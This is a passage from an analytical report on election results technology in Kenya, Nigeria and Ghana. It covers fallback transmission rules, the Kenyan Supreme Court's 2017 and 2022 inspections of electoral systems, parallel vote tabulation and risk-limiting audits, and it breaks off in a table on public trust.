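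The choice is harder for identification than for transmission. When a fingerprint machine fails, officials must either let a waiting voter vote or send them away. When an upload fails, people have already voted and a signed form exists. The law can therefore require the upload without cancelling anybody's vote, by making officials wait for the image or compare the paper form with the party agents' copies before they use it. Waiting is also risky, because rumours and unrest can grow while a country has no result. But a delay of a few hours at a ward centre does much less harm than a lost vote, and judges should be more willing to enforce a rule when they can remedy a breach with so little harm.

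### What a fallback should specify

A well-drafted fallback rule specifies what triggers it, so that officials cannot decide this for themselves. For transmission, the trigger might be a set number of failed attempts over a set period, with separate rules for a missing network, a server error and a broken device. The commission can also publish a list of polling stations without coverage beforehand, so that claims of network failure anywhere else attract attention. According to IFES's *Lessons on the Use of Technology in Elections*, Kenya's Supreme Court criticised the electoral commission for its delay in 2017 in announcing that it could not transmit from some areas and in explaining what it would do instead.

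Each use of the fallback then needs a record made at the time. The device could log the hour and error message for every attempt, which would be harder to invent afterwards than an officer's recollection. The presiding officer could add a short written reason. In Ghana, a single badly explained space on the pink sheets produced figures that divided the country's highest court, so any new form needs to have few questions and officers need training to fill it in.

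Party agents and observers can witness the failure by signing the record and photographing it. But the law should not require their signatures, because a party could then block a result by withdrawing its agent. Nigeria's Act provides that an agent's absence or refusal to act does not invalidate steps that officials otherwise carry out properly. An official from outside the polling station, such as one at the ward centre, could examine the device and confirm the failure before anyone relies on the paper form.

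The fallback also needs limits. *Real-Time E-Transmission of Results and Its Impact on the 2027 General Elections*, a paper by Nigeria's legislative research institute, suggests requiring the upload within 60 to 120 minutes of the end of polling, with allowances for poor coverage. The duty to upload should continue after the deadline, so that officials delayed by a bad connection must still publish the results. If a large share of the stations in one ward report failures, the ward's official could hold back its total until someone has compared the forms. That pause needs a time limit, because a losing party might otherwise create failures to delay the result.

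Somebody should review the use of the fallback afterwards, even if no candidate complains. Under the 2026 Act, INEC can review a declaration within seven days, but only if an official may have made it under duress or by knowingly and wilfully breaking the collation rules. A routine check of a random sample of fallback stations would also find carelessness, and would give officials a reason to keep honest records. The reviewer could correct a total, order a recount or refer an officer for prosecution without requiring a new election. IFES warns that repeat elections are costly and may suffer from the same faults. It notes that many countries annul a result only if the irregularities affected the outcome, but still prosecute the people responsible.

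A court still has to decide whom to believe when the record is missing. Okeke suggests that tribunals could presume the electronic result is correct, or make whoever claims a communication failure prove it. The second approach seems fairer because INEC, not the losing candidate, holds the devices and server logs. But it should not automatically lead to cancelled votes, because an officer's poor paperwork does not make the polling station count false. Okeke thinks the Act does not clearly support either approach, and expects tribunals to reach conflicting decisions before the higher courts settle the matter.

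## Opening the system to inspection: Kenya in 2017 and 2022

A losing candidate who suspects that election technology was misused usually has to get the evidence from the commission he is accusing. Raila Odinga tried to do this after Kenya's last two general elections. The Supreme Court annulled the 2017 election, in which Uhuru Kenyatta's official lead over him was 1.44 million votes, but unanimously upheld the 2022 result, in which William Ruto's lead was only 233,211. Three of the four judges who annulled the first result also upheld the second, so a change of judges does not explain the difference. The quality of Odinga's evidence mattered, but so did how much the electoral commission (IEBC) let outsiders inspect.

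### 2017: figures without forms

Kenya's tablet system, KIEMS, was supposed to send every typed result with an image of its Form 34A, but a configuration mistake let officers send figures alone. The national tallying centre displayed totals before the supporting forms were available. Odinga's lawyers said that 10,056 polling stations had reported results without a form.

The commission's lawyer replied that the figures on the screen were only "statistics" and played no part in the official result. This puzzled the judges, according to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017*, the judgment that annulled the election. Presiding officers had typed the figures from the same forms they photographed, so the figures should have matched the forms.

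Constituency officials add up their Forms 34A on a Form 34B, and the commission's chair adds up the Forms 34B on a Form 34C. The chair, Wafula Chebukati, used the Forms 34B to declare Kenyatta the winner on 11 August, three days after the vote. The commission admitted that it was still missing results from 11,883 polling stations at the time. On 15 August it still lacked authentic Forms 34A from 5,015 stations, which the judges said represented up to 3.5 million votes. At the national averages for registration and turnout, those stations would have produced about 1.9 million votes. That is more than Kenyatta's lead, although only enormous errors could have changed the winner.

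Two days before the election, the commission announced that about 11,000 of the 40,883 polling stations had no 3G or 4G coverage. It told presiding officers there to travel until they found a signal. In court, it said these stations had instead sent their results on paper, under the fallback in section 44A. The judges did not accept that a missing network was a failure of technology. The commission was supposed to publish a coverage map at least 45 days before the vote, and it had assured the country that the technology would not fail. Many of the stations were in counties with fairly good roads, so the judges thought officers could have reached a signal within a few hours.

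The commission also faced these questions without Chris Msando, its murdered head of technology, who could have explained the system.

### What the court ordered and what it received

Kenya's constitution gives the Supreme Court 14 days to decide a challenge to a presidential election. Odinga filed his on 18 August. A week later he asked for his experts to be allowed to copy the contents of the tablets and servers, read the source code and question staff at Safran, the French supplier. His lawyers said the whole inspection would take a few hours. Opposing lawyers said any meaningful access to the software would take at least three weeks, and Kenyatta's technology adviser estimated that the computer logs ran to about 100,000 pages.

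On 28 August, with less than four days left, the Supreme Court of Kenya ruled on access in *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017). It refused the request concerning Safran because the company was abroad and not a party to the case, and it let the commission keep passwords, server locations and software versions secret. But it gave Odinga and Kenyatta read-only access to a long list of records, which they could view and copy but not change. Two university lecturers in information technology, Joseph Sevilla and Elijah Omwenga, were to supervise the technical part with a member of the court's staff and report by 5 p.m. the next day.

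The list included proof of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Kenya's regulations required a professional to certify these tests. The table shows the main technical items the court ordered and what the commission produced.

| What the court ordered | What the commission produced |
|---|---|
| Information on firewalls, which filter connections to the system | Nothing on how it had configured its internal firewalls |
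| Certified copies of the penetration-test certificates | Uncertified papers that did not meet the regulations |
| The location of each tablet from 5 to 11 August | The locations of the polling stations |
| Lists of tablets used and unused | Lists that left unclear which tablets it had deployed |
| Agreements with technical partners, and a list of the software links through which they exchanged data | The agreements, but not the list of links |
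| Logs showing who had entered the servers, the tablet database and the public website | Logs on a hard disk whose source it would not disclose |
| Scanned Forms 34A and 34B, with the option of copying them | A chance to view them shortly before the hearing closed, without copying |

The commission offered some live access to its servers at about 3:50 pm on 29 August, 70 minutes before the experts' report was due, but the parties could not view the logs. The deadline may explain some of this. A day is very little time to assemble records from a national computer system, and the constitution left the court no room to allow more. The penetration-test certificates are harder to excuse, because the commission should have had them on file before voting began.

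The paper forms were easier to inspect, but some lacked security features that the commission had cited as protection for all of them. A director of the commission had sworn that every results form carried features such as watermarks and serial numbers, and that one of these features made the forms "almost impossible to counterfeit". The court's registrar found that 56 of the 291 constituency forms (Forms 34B), about a fifth, had no watermark and 31 had no serial number. The commission's lawyer then argued that the law did not require such features and that the commission had added them out of caution. The Form 34C that the commission produced was a copy certified by a lawyer, and nobody accounted for the original.

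The judges also treated the polling-station forms as widely defective, but on weaker evidence. The registrar examined 4,299 forms from five counties, and only 11 lacked a watermark. Several hundred were carbon copies, which is unsurprising because the commission had designed Form 34A to produce them. The judges described the same 269 forms as unsigned in one paragraph of the judgment and unstamped in another.

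### What the judges inferred from the refusal

When a party holds evidence and will not produce it, a court may assume the evidence would have damaged that party's case. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It stops people from benefiting by hiding or destroying records, and is especially useful when, as here, only one side could know what the records contained.

The Supreme Court of Kenya held that the commission had disobeyed its order in critical areas, which left the court no option but to accept Odinga's claims about the system. The court inferred that either outsiders had broken in and interfered with the data, the commission's own officials had interfered with it, or the commission had bungled the transmission, could not verify its data and would not admit it. The third explanation involves no fraud, and the judges never decided which of the three was true.

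They also did not find that anyone had changed a vote. They said that nobody had produced evidence of unlawful voting or counting, and that they could not tell how many votes the irregularities had affected. They said they had no grounds to accuse any official of a crime, and instead saw "a systemic institutional problem".

The judges could still annul the election because they read section 83 of Kenya's Elections Act as allowing a court to do so on either of two grounds, that the election violated the principles of the constitution or that breaches of the law affected the result. The constitution requires a voting system to be verifiable and transparent, among other things. The commission declared a winner before it had all the forms and then kept its logs closed, so the election did not meet this requirement, regardless of who got more votes.

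Under this rule a commission cannot defend an unverifiable result by pointing out that nobody has proved it wrong. But the rule also meant that millions of people who had voted properly lost their vote because of what officials did afterwards, and that Kenyans never learned whether the totals had been right.

### The dissent

Two of the six judges who decided the case, Njoki Ndung'u and Jackton Ojwang, dissented. Nation's *Ruling reveals a court beset by disagreements* reported that they accused the majority of putting procedure ahead of the substance of the election. In *Summarised Dissenting Opinion of Njoki Ndungu, SCJ*, Ndung'u argued that the polling station is the heart of an election. Party agents had agreed the counts there, and Odinga had not challenged them. She asked how a fault in sending the results could cancel the choice voters had already made.

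In her full opinion, she argued that her colleagues should have tested Odinga's claims more directly, by checking them against the certified copies of the results forms that the commission had filed in court and inspecting the ballots if they were still in doubt. She examined the 291 constituency forms and the disputed polling-station forms herself and found them in order, according to Nation's *Forms 34A, 34B were in order*.

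She also thought the majority had misread its own order, which in her view told the commission to supply a read-only copy of the logs but never gave Odinga access to the servers. The wording partly supports her, because the ruling required the commission to issue the logs "in soft copy" (as computer files), and a hard disk of log files seems to fit that description. But a log is useful only if people know where it came from. The court's experts said the commission could have shown this by letting everyone view the logs on the server or by extracting them in front of Odinga's agents. It did neither, and Ndung'u's reading does not account for the missing certificates or tablet locations.

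Ndung'u was more persuasive about the gap between contests. About 459,000 more people had voted for president than for county governors, and the majority faulted the commission for not explaining the difference. She pointed out that nobody has to vote in all six contests. In 2022 the court dismissed a similar argument about 33,208 extra presidential votes, partly because prisoners and Kenyans abroad vote only for president. The 2017 gap was nearly 14 times as large and deserved an explanation, but a gap alone does not prove ballot stuffing.

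Checking the forms as Ndung'u proposed would have addressed the question most voters cared about, who had won, but it would have been hard to do properly for more than 40,000 polling stations in the days available. The commission could have avoided the problem by publishing all the forms before it declared a winner. The majority made this point with an imaginary speech in which Chebukati admitted that he had not checked the constituency totals against the Forms 34A but invited anyone to do so on the public website. They said such a statement would have been "spectacularly re-assuring".

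### The repeat election

The constitution required a new election within 60 days. Chebukati, the head of the commission, was still unsure how to apply the court's judgment. Nine days before the vote, *Raila Amolo Odinga Another Vs IEBC 2 Others* (Ojwang, 2017) recorded that he had returned to the court with questions about what the judgment required, including one about the status of the figures on Forms 34B, the commission's results forms.

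Odinga refused to take part in the repeat election, saying the commission had not made the changes he demanded. Kenyatta won about 98% of the vote on 26 October. Turnout fell from about 79% in August to below 40%, and protests prevented voting in parts of western Kenya where Odinga was strongest. The Supreme Court upheld the second result in November. Opening the system to inspection after the August election had allowed the court to reject an unverifiable result, but it did not lead to an election that both sides accepted.

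### 2022: forms that anyone could add up

In 2022 the commission published scanned forms on its website. Odinga could compare them with the forms his agents had collected, so he needed less from the commission to make a case.

The voter register was less open. The accounting firm KPMG audited it for the commission and reported in June. The commission published a summary that month but did not put the report on its website until 2 August, a week before the vote. It argued that publishing the full report would endanger the system and break the law on personal data. According to the petitioners, the auditors had found that somebody had moved voters to other polling stations without their knowledge. Fourteen user accounts unconnected with voter registration could also change voters' records. In *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022), the Supreme Court of Kenya accepted the commission's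 explanation that it had reversed the improper transfers, suspended five employees and reported the matter to prosecutors.

The audit did some good because it led the commission to correct the register. It helped outsiders much less, because it was published a week before the vote and they had no time to check the corrections. The court replied that nobody had shown the delay harmed any voter, but outsiders who received the report so late would have struggled to find such harm.

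### What the inspection of the server found

Odinga argued that somebody had intercepted the forms between the polling stations and the website, changed the figures and sent them on. One of his witnesses said the commission had released more than 11,000 altered forms in eight minutes. On 30 August the court ordered an inspection of the server, and the registrar reported two days later.

The parties' agents, including a computer specialist from Odinga's coalition, watched the commission's technicians demonstrate the system. When a presiding officer photographed a Form 34A, the tablet turned the image into a PDF file and sent it to a storage server. Software on the server checked the form's security marks and either published the form or rejected it and recorded why. The agents also saw the system's design, password policy and user access levels. They sampled the logs for 8 to 29 August and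 found no sign that anyone had deleted or altered a file.

After the comparison, the judges concluded that some of Odinga's own logs came from the 2017 election and others were "outright forgeries". One log was dated 2017. John Githongo, an anti-corruption campaigner, had sworn a statement based on the story of a supposed hacker, who said his team had changed the results for governors as well as for president. But the commission had not transmitted the governors' results in that way. Githongo tried to withdraw the statement.

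The paper forms were the best evidence against interception. The registrar compared the original forms from the disputed polling stations with the images on the website and the certified copies filed in court, and they matched. Two of Odinga's lawyers had produced different versions, which they said came from party agents, but none of those agents gave evidence. Even if their versions had been genuine, they would have shifted only 2,793 votes across the 41 polling stations that Odinga's side had analysed.

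Some of the court's other reasoning was weaker. The judges said that a forger would have needed agents in all 11,000 polling stations to learn the turnout before changing the results. That would be true of someone adding votes. But Odinga alleged that somebody had moved votes from him to Ruto and left the total unchanged, and a forger would need only the figures on the form to do that.

### What was still unsatisfactory

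The 2022 inspection was much better than the one in 2017, but it was brief and the commission's staff controlled it. The court said the commission had withheld only the names of the people who held administrators' passwords. Yet the court's list of what the commission handed over does not mention the penetration-test certificates, which the court had again ordered it to provide. The court also said any further access "would not have been of use", but nobody could know that without having the access.

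The results server also hosted several smaller virtual servers for work unrelated to the election, and the parties did not inspect those. The judges considered them irrelevant, but recommended that the commission keep election servers separate in future so that a court could take a full forensic copy without breaching agreements with other companies. Experts could use such a copy to examine the system at length and away from the commission's staff.

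In 2022, Odinga's side said that the supplier, Smartmatic, ran the technology while the commission's own staff could not see how it worked. The court accepted that the commission had to buy a system because it could not build one, and found that Smartmatic's technicians had supported their own equipment without access to the results transmission system. It still advised the commission to let only its own staff access the results servers during elections, unless outside help was absolutely necessary. The commission's staff demonstrated the system themselves, which counts in the commission's favour. In 2017, by contrast, much of the technical knowledge had stayed with the French supplier, as Passanti and Pommerolle found, and the court could not easily reach the people who understood the system best.

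The commission's worst failure that year was a split among its members, which had little to do with technology. As Chebukati prepared to declare the result on 15 August, four of the seven commissioners appeared at a Nairobi hotel and disowned it, calling the final stage of the tallying "opaque". Television stations showed both events on a split screen, and voters at home had no way to tell whether the four were exposing a fraud or had fallen out with their chair. The judges later found that the four had taken part in the tallying until the last moment and had produced no document pointing to a different result. The judges also held that Chebukati had no right to exclude other commissioners from the work, and struck down the regulation that appeared to give him sole control of it.

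The court said there had been no hacking "in any form", a stronger claim than the Carter Center's finding of no evidence that anyone had exploited the system's weaknesses. A two-day inspection of sampled logs can support the Carter Center's wording better than the court's.

The judges also asked for more than 14 days to hear such cases. In both years, the deadline limited what anyone could inspect. A longer hearing would give experts time to examine a system properly but also prolong uncertainty in a country where a disputed result has led to mass violence.

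### Secrecy and security

In 2017 the commission said that revealing its firewall settings would expose the system to attack. This was a serious concern, because the settings show which connections a system accepts, and an attacker could use that knowledge in the new election that the court might order within weeks. The experts were also working for Odinga, one of the candidates. But Sevilla and Omwenga disagreed, saying that without the information it was hard to establish whether anyone had hacked the system.

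Both sides could have been right, because the risk depends on who sees the settings. The commission could have shown them only to the court's two experts, under a secrecy order, and changed them before the next vote. The court had already excluded the most dangerous details, such as passwords. Security concerns also do not explain most of what was missing. A certificate can show that a penetration test took place without listing the weaknesses it found, and telling the court which server a set of logs came from would not help anyone break into it.

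The commission had a better reason for secrecy in 2022, when it withheld the names of its system administrators for their safety. Fear for their safety was reasonable five years after Msando's murder. The parties could still see how many levels of access there were and what each allowed, but without the names it was harder to ask whether the right people held the passwords.

### Seeing, inspecting and understanding

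Anyone with a television could watch the results arrive in 2017, but the broadcast gave viewers nothing to check. The forms posted online in 2022 carried figures and signatures that people outside the commission could compare with their own copies. Only a few agents could inspect the server, and they had only a couple of days.

Even people with access may not understand what they are looking at. In 2022 the tablets took colour photographs in one file format but the website showed black-and-white PDFs, so Odinga's side argued that somebody could have altered the forms during the conversion. One of his senior lawyers confused the names of the file formats while explaining this to the judges and had to withdraw part of the explanation. The live demonstration answered the question by showing that the tablet made the PDF itself before sending it.

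The Supreme Court of Kenya's standard shifted between the two cases. In 2017 it wrote that the commission must use election systems "that the voter can understand". In 2022 it said that a secure system for more than 22 million voters could not be simple in the ordinary sense, and noted that the commission had trained its staff and the candidates' agents to use it. The later view is more realistic about computers, but knowing how to operate a tablet does not show a person whether the server behind it handles the results correctly.

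Few voters can interpret a server log, so in both 2017 and 2022 most had to rely on experts, judges or politicians to do it for them.

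## Checks that do not depend on the commission's technology

Voters do not need to understand election technology if independent checks can test the result without relying on it or on the commission. Officials count the ballots by hand in front of party agents, so every polling station has a result before any machine transmits one. Parties can collect the figures from every station, observers can collect them from a random sample, and auditors can examine the ballots.

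### A party's own count

Before Ghana's 2016 election, the opposition NPP distrusted both the voter register and Charlotte Osei, the electoral commission's new chair. Cheeseman and colleagues describe how the party put great effort into recruiting and training agents and built its own system for adding up results. Soon after the vote, it had a full set of figures supported by photographs of the pink sheets.

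The NPP never needed this evidence, because it won the official count. Some of its politicians believe that their tally, together with an estimate by observers, prevented the other side from manipulating the result. This belief is hard to test, because the result would have been the same if nobody had planned to cheat. But the tally would have worked even if all the commission's equipment had failed, and it would have let the party name the polling stations where an official figure was wrong.

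Kenya's opposition could not do this in 2013, when it had no agents at over 10% of polling stations. Even a smaller gap can matter in a close race. In 2022, ELOG found that agents from Raila Odinga's coalition were present and signed the presidential results at 92.3% of polling stations, and agents from William Ruto's party at 92.0%. On those figures, Odinga's coalition had no signed copy from about 3,500 stations. At the national average number of votes per station, those stations would have held about 1.1 million votes, nearly five times Ruto's lead. Parties also struggle most to find agents in their rivals' strongholds, so the missing stations are not a random sample.

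Published forms can fill part of the gap. Kenya's 2022 website allowed people to download the forms in bulk, and ELOG's observers saw a copy posted outside 94.8% of polling stations, up from 86.5% in 2017. But a party that had no agent at the count can use a matching form to confirm only that nobody changed the figures afterwards.

A full tally is easiest for large, established parties. In Ghana's 2020 election, both main parties had agents at over 99% of polling stations, according to the observer coalition CODEO (Citi Newsroom, 2020). Peter Obi's party was in a much weaker position in Nigeria in 2023.

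### Estimating the result from a sample

Parallel vote tabulation needs far fewer people. A non-partisan group draws a random sample of polling stations and sends trained observers to each for the whole day. In Kenya in 2022, ELOG's observers arrived at 5:30 am, watched the voting and the count, and sent in the announced figures by coded text message. The group then checked the reports for errors and estimated the national result.

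Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025) distinguishes parallel vote tabulation from an exit poll, which asks voters how they voted and depends on honest answers. It also advises organisers to keep the list of sampled stations secret until election day, so that nobody can target them.

The margin of error for a candidate's share is roughly:

1.96 × s / √n

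Here n is the number of polling stations in the sample, and s is the standard deviation of the candidate's share, which measures how much support varies from station to station. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin. If s is 0.30 and n is 1,500, the margin is 1.96 × 0.30 / 38.7, or about 1.5 percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many stations. The formula treats all stations as equal in size, so real calculations are more complicated.

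Treating the number of voters as the sample size, instead of the number of polling stations, would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. CODEO (2012) collected results from 1,492 Ghanaian polling stations where 635,014 people had voted. If it had picked that many voters individually from across the country, the margin of error would have been about 0.12 points. Its margin of error for John Mahama's share was 1.33 points, because people who live near each other often vote alike, so 400 ballots from one village provide less information about the country than 400 from all over it.

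The National Democratic Institute, which helps observer groups run these counts, is optimistic about their precision. Its *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* says groups typically design their samples for a margin of error of half a percentage point. With s at 0.30, that would take nearly 14,000 stations, and the national estimates for leading candidates in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana have had margins of error of more than a point.

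### When the method cannot name a winner

Officially, Ruto won 50.49% of the vote in 2022 and Odinga 48.85%, a gap of 1.64 points. In the example above, each candidate's share could be off by 1.5 points. Since almost every vote that did not go to one of them went to the other, the gap could be off by about 3 points, so the sample would be too small to show who had won. Reducing that uncertainty to 1.64 points would take about 5,000 stations.

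ELOG used reports from 990 polling stations to estimate that Ruto had won 50.7% of the vote and Odinga 48.7%, each with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The official figures fell within those ranges, and ELOG said its estimate corroborated them, but a narrow win for Odinga would also have fallen within the ranges. The estimate did make large fraud during the tallying unlikely, because adding five points to Ruto's share would have put his official result well outside his range.

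ELOG's estimate mattered because it came the day after four of the seven commissioners disowned the result. ELOG left the final decision to the Supreme Court, according to Africanews' *Independent observer group backs Kenya's presidential poll results* (2022). The forms on the commission's website were better evidence of who had won than the estimate, because adding up every form involves no sampling error.

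A similar problem arises when a candidate needs more than half the vote to avoid a second round. In Kenya's 2013 election, ELOG (2013) estimated Uhuru Kenyatta's share at 49.7%, with a range from 47.0% to 52.4%. Its claim that it could "confidently verify" the official figure of 50.07% was too strong, because a share of 49.9%, which would have forced a second round, fitted the estimate equally well. CODEO's 2012 range for Mahama, 50.05% to 52.71%, narrowly supported his first-round win.

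### Nigeria in 2023 and Ghana in 2024

For Nigeria's presidential election, Yiaga Africa sent observers in pairs to 1,507 polling stations and used results from 1,453 of them. Its *Post-Election Statement on the 2023 Presidential Election* (2023) put Bola Tinubu's party between 34.4% and 37.4%, the People's Democratic Party between 28.3% and 31.1%, and Obi's Labour Party between 24.2% and 28.4%. Tinubu's official share was 36.6%. His range was entirely above the others, so the estimate supported his victory, but the other two ranges overlapped slightly, so it did not establish who came second.

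The same sample also exposed the false total in Rivers State. INEC gave Tinubu 44.2% there, but Yiaga Africa estimated 21.7%, with a margin of error of 5 points. INEC gave Obi 33.4%, against an estimate of 50.8% with a margin of error of 10.6 points. The margins were wide because the sample included few stations from any one state, but the official figures were still far outside them. In Imo State, INEC gave Tinubu 14.2%, against an estimate of 5.1%.

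A national estimate can be correct and still miss serious fraud in one state. Correcting the Rivers result would have changed Tinubu's national lead by less than one percentage point, too little for the national sample to detect.

Yiaga Africa also estimated turnout at 29.4%, plus or minus one percentage point, while the official figure was about 27%. Polling stations where officials held no vote or cancelled the result could explain much of the difference. The group warned that its figures could not account for people kept from voting by violence, intimidation or polling stations that opened late.

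In Ghana in 2024, the gap between the two leading candidates was wide enough for a sample to identify the winner easily. Ghana News Agency's *CODEO confirms presidential results, affirms accuracy* reports that CODEO estimated 56.9% for Mahama and 41.3% for Mahamudu Bawumia, with margins of error of about 1.2 points. The commission had declared 56.55% and 41.61%, with results from nine of the 276 constituencies still missing.

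### What a matching estimate leaves open

These estimates start from the figures officials announce at polling stations. If officials stuffed ballot boxes everywhere and the observers missed it, the estimate and the official result would agree, and both would be wrong. If the stuffing happened only where nobody was watching, as the Ghana experiment gives some reason to expect, the official result would differ from the estimate, and a large enough fraud would be detectable.

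Kenya's August 2017 election shows that an election can be flawed even when an independent check supports its totals. ELOG collected results from 1,692 stations and estimated 54.0% for Kenyatta and 44.9% for Odinga, within half a point of the official shares, according to The Standard's *ELOG releases parallel presidential results*. With a margin of error of 1.9 points, this is good evidence that nobody reversed the outcome by changing figures between the polling stations and Nairobi. The Supreme Court still annulled the election because of how the commission handled the results, a problem the observers' estimate could not fix.

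### Software independence

Computer scientists in the United States faced a harder problem, because many voters there used machines that kept no paper record. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a test for such equipment. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A machine that stores votes only in its memory fails the test, since a recount would just repeat what the software recorded.

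People can easily check hand-counted paper ballots without the commission's technology. They could not have checked the typed totals on Kenya's screens in 2017 from the screens alone, but a signed form for each figure would give them a way to find a mistake. Errors in fingerprint checks are harder to detect. If a matching program wrongly rejected more voters in one region than in another, it could change who won, and the rejected voters would leave no ballots to recount. Only a reliable record of the people officials turned away would reveal the problem.

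Passing the test does not make a result trustworthy. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that the definition rules out relying on software but does not specify what to rely on instead, and that a paper record is no help if it is incomplete or altered.

### Risk-limiting audits

A risk-limiting audit uses the paper ballots to check who won. Stark, the statistician who introduced these audits in 2007, defines them by a guarantee that if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a known chance, called the risk limit, of failing to correct it before it becomes final (Stark 2022). With a risk limit of 5%, the audit would correct a wrong outcome at least 95% of the time. This is different from a 5% chance that the wrong candidate won.

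In the simplest version, ballot polling, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot. *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, measures that evidence with a running score that starts at 1. If the reported result is 55% to 45%, each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit stops when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

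If the race was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise the score by a tenth or lower it by a tenth, so on average the score stays at 1. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even smaller.

If the reported result is right, the score tends to rise. Write m for the winner's margin as a fraction of the vote, here 0.10, and α for the risk limit. The multipliers are 1 + m and 1 − m, and each ballot raises the logarithm of the score by an average of:

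½(1 + m) ln(1 + m) + ½(1 − m) ln(1 − m) ≈ m²/2

The logarithm has to reach ln(1/α), so the average number of ballots is about:

2 ln(1/α) / m²

With m at 0.10 and α at 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0 and the formula gives about 600 ballots. The total number of votes does not appear in the formula, so 600 would be about right for a city or a country. Some audits will need more by chance. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) puts the sample needed for a 90% chance of finishing at two to four times the average.

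Close races require auditors to check far more ballots. For Kenya's margin in 2022, the formula gives about 22,000. That is a small fraction of the roughly 300,000 votes cast at the stations in ELOG's sample, but it could confirm the winner, which ELOG's figures could not, because auditors would draw each ballot separately from the whole country.

The method can also lead to a full count even when the reported winner did win. Rivest's *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of an election that a candidate won by 60% to 40% but officials reported as 70% to 30%. The BRAVO rule would probably lead to a hand count of all the ballots. That may be useful in a country where officials inflate totals in party strongholds.

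### Could Kenya, Nigeria or Ghana use one?

A risk-limiting audit is only as reliable as the ballots it samples. Officials need a list of where each ballot box is and how many ballots it holds. They also need a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who held the boxes, with seals that show whether a box has been opened. *SOBA* (2011) argues that a separate audit of these procedures should always precede the risk-limiting audit, because without secure storage even a full recount might not show how people voted.

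In Kenya, auditors would have to find and open perhaps 17,000 boxes to check 22,000 randomly chosen ballots. It might be more practical to recount whole boxes from a random sample of stations and compare each count with its results form. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (Shein and Brown, 2021) describes a similar method, called batch-level comparison.

Ottoboni and colleagues propose another solution to the transport problem, in which staff at each polling station select ballots at random on election night. In Kenya, a 1% sample would be about three ballots per station, drawn before the box left and while party agents could still watch. But the commission's own staff would draw the sample, and they would draw it from a box that included any stuffed ballots.

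There appears to be no record of a risk-limiting audit in Kenya, Nigeria or Ghana. Most trials have been in the United States, where Colorado began statewide audits in 2017, and Denmark has also tested the method. These audits are less urgent where people already count ballots by hand in front of rival parties. The proven fraud in Rivers happened after the count, and publishing every form on time would guard against that kind of fraud for less money than an audit.

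### Evidence that could convince the loser

Philip Stark and David Wagner argued in 2012 that election officials should produce evidence for each result instead of asking for trust. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) summarises this approach as "Evidence = auditability + auditing". Losing candidates are the least likely to trust an electoral commission, so the evidence should be good enough to persuade one who suspects both the machines and the people running them. Party tallies, observers' samples and ballot audits can all provide such evidence, but each has practical limits.

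A party that wants an agent at every Kenyan polling station must find more than 46,000 people. Observing a sample of stations costs less, but Yiaga Africa still relied on more than 4,800 volunteers in 2023, with money from the European Union, the United States and Britain. That funding may shrink when donors are also buying machines. Foreign funding also makes it easier for politicians to portray an estimate as outside interference, a risk the Westminster Foundation for Democracy mentions.

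Observer coverage is often worst where the check matters most. Yiaga Africa's *Results Verification Statement on the November 2023 Governorship Elections* (2023) explains that the group could not verify the result in Imo State because reports were missing and there were many serious incidents. The polling stations that observers cannot reach probably differ from the rest, so adding observers elsewhere would not solve the problem.

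A losing party can also publish a false tally, perhaps backed by forms that do not match the originals, like those Odinga's lawyers produced in 2022. Outsiders can test a party's tally only if the party publishes the figures and the form for each polling station, and they have good reason to doubt a national total published alone. Honest observers can also face attacks. After Yiaga Africa questioned the official results of the 2024 election in Edo State, GNDEM, an international network of observer groups, condemned efforts to discredit Yiaga.

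Some losing candidates will not accept any evidence, and others have complaints that a correct vote total would not resolve. Ghana's NPP went to court in 2012 over unverified voters, and CODEO's estimate had no bearing on that complaint. In 2024 the NPP's candidate, Bawumia, conceded before the commission declared a result or CODEO published its estimate, according to African Elections Project's *Remain calm, allow EC to officially declare results, CODEO urges*. He had lost by about 15 points. In a race as close as Kenya's in 2022, a losing candidate has more reason to refuse to concede, and a sample of polling stations is least able to prove him wrong.

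## What the technology did to public trust

In October 2017, about a month after Kenya's Supreme Court annulled Uhuru Kenyatta's victory, 49% of Kenyans believed he had "really won", according to an Ipsos poll that Cheeseman and colleagues report. In 2022 the electoral commission put almost every results form online, and the court upheld William Ruto's victory. In a TIFA poll after that ruling, 48% said Ruto had really won. The two figures are almost the same even though voters had far better evidence in 2022, and both are slightly below the winner's official share of the vote.

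The comparison is rough because two different companies ran the polls, one about two months after the vote and the other eight months after. Ruto's official lead was also less than a sixth of Kenyatta's, so people had more reason to doubt it. Without the published forms, even fewer might have believed he had won.

In an Ipsos poll that same month, 58% of Kenyans said digital elections are "always more free and fair", so at least 9% trusted the technology but did not accept the result. These views are compatible, because people who distrust officials may put more trust in machines.

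### Trust before and after each election

The longest record of public trust comes from Afrobarometer, a research network that has surveyed African countries since 1999. Its interviewers ask people face to face, "How much do you trust each of the following" (Kenyan wording from World Bank, 2021), and list institutions including the electoral commission. People can answer "not at all", "just a little", "somewhat" or "a lot", or say they don't know enough to judge. Afrobarometer counts "somewhat" and "a lot" as trust. With samples of 1,600 to 2,400 people, a change of three or four percentage points between surveys may be due to chance.

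The table shows these figures alongside eight elections. The last column gives the share of people who later called the election completely free and fair, or free and fair with minor problems.

| Election | Technology | Trust in commission before | Trust in commission after | Called it largely free and fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana 2012 | Fingerprint machines broke down at about 19% of polling stations | 59% (2012) | 37% (2014) | 46% |
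| Ghana 2016 | Far fewer breakdowns | 37% (2014) | 54% (2017) | 87% |
| Ghana 2020 | New fingerprint machines | 53% (2019) | 33% (2022) | 64% |
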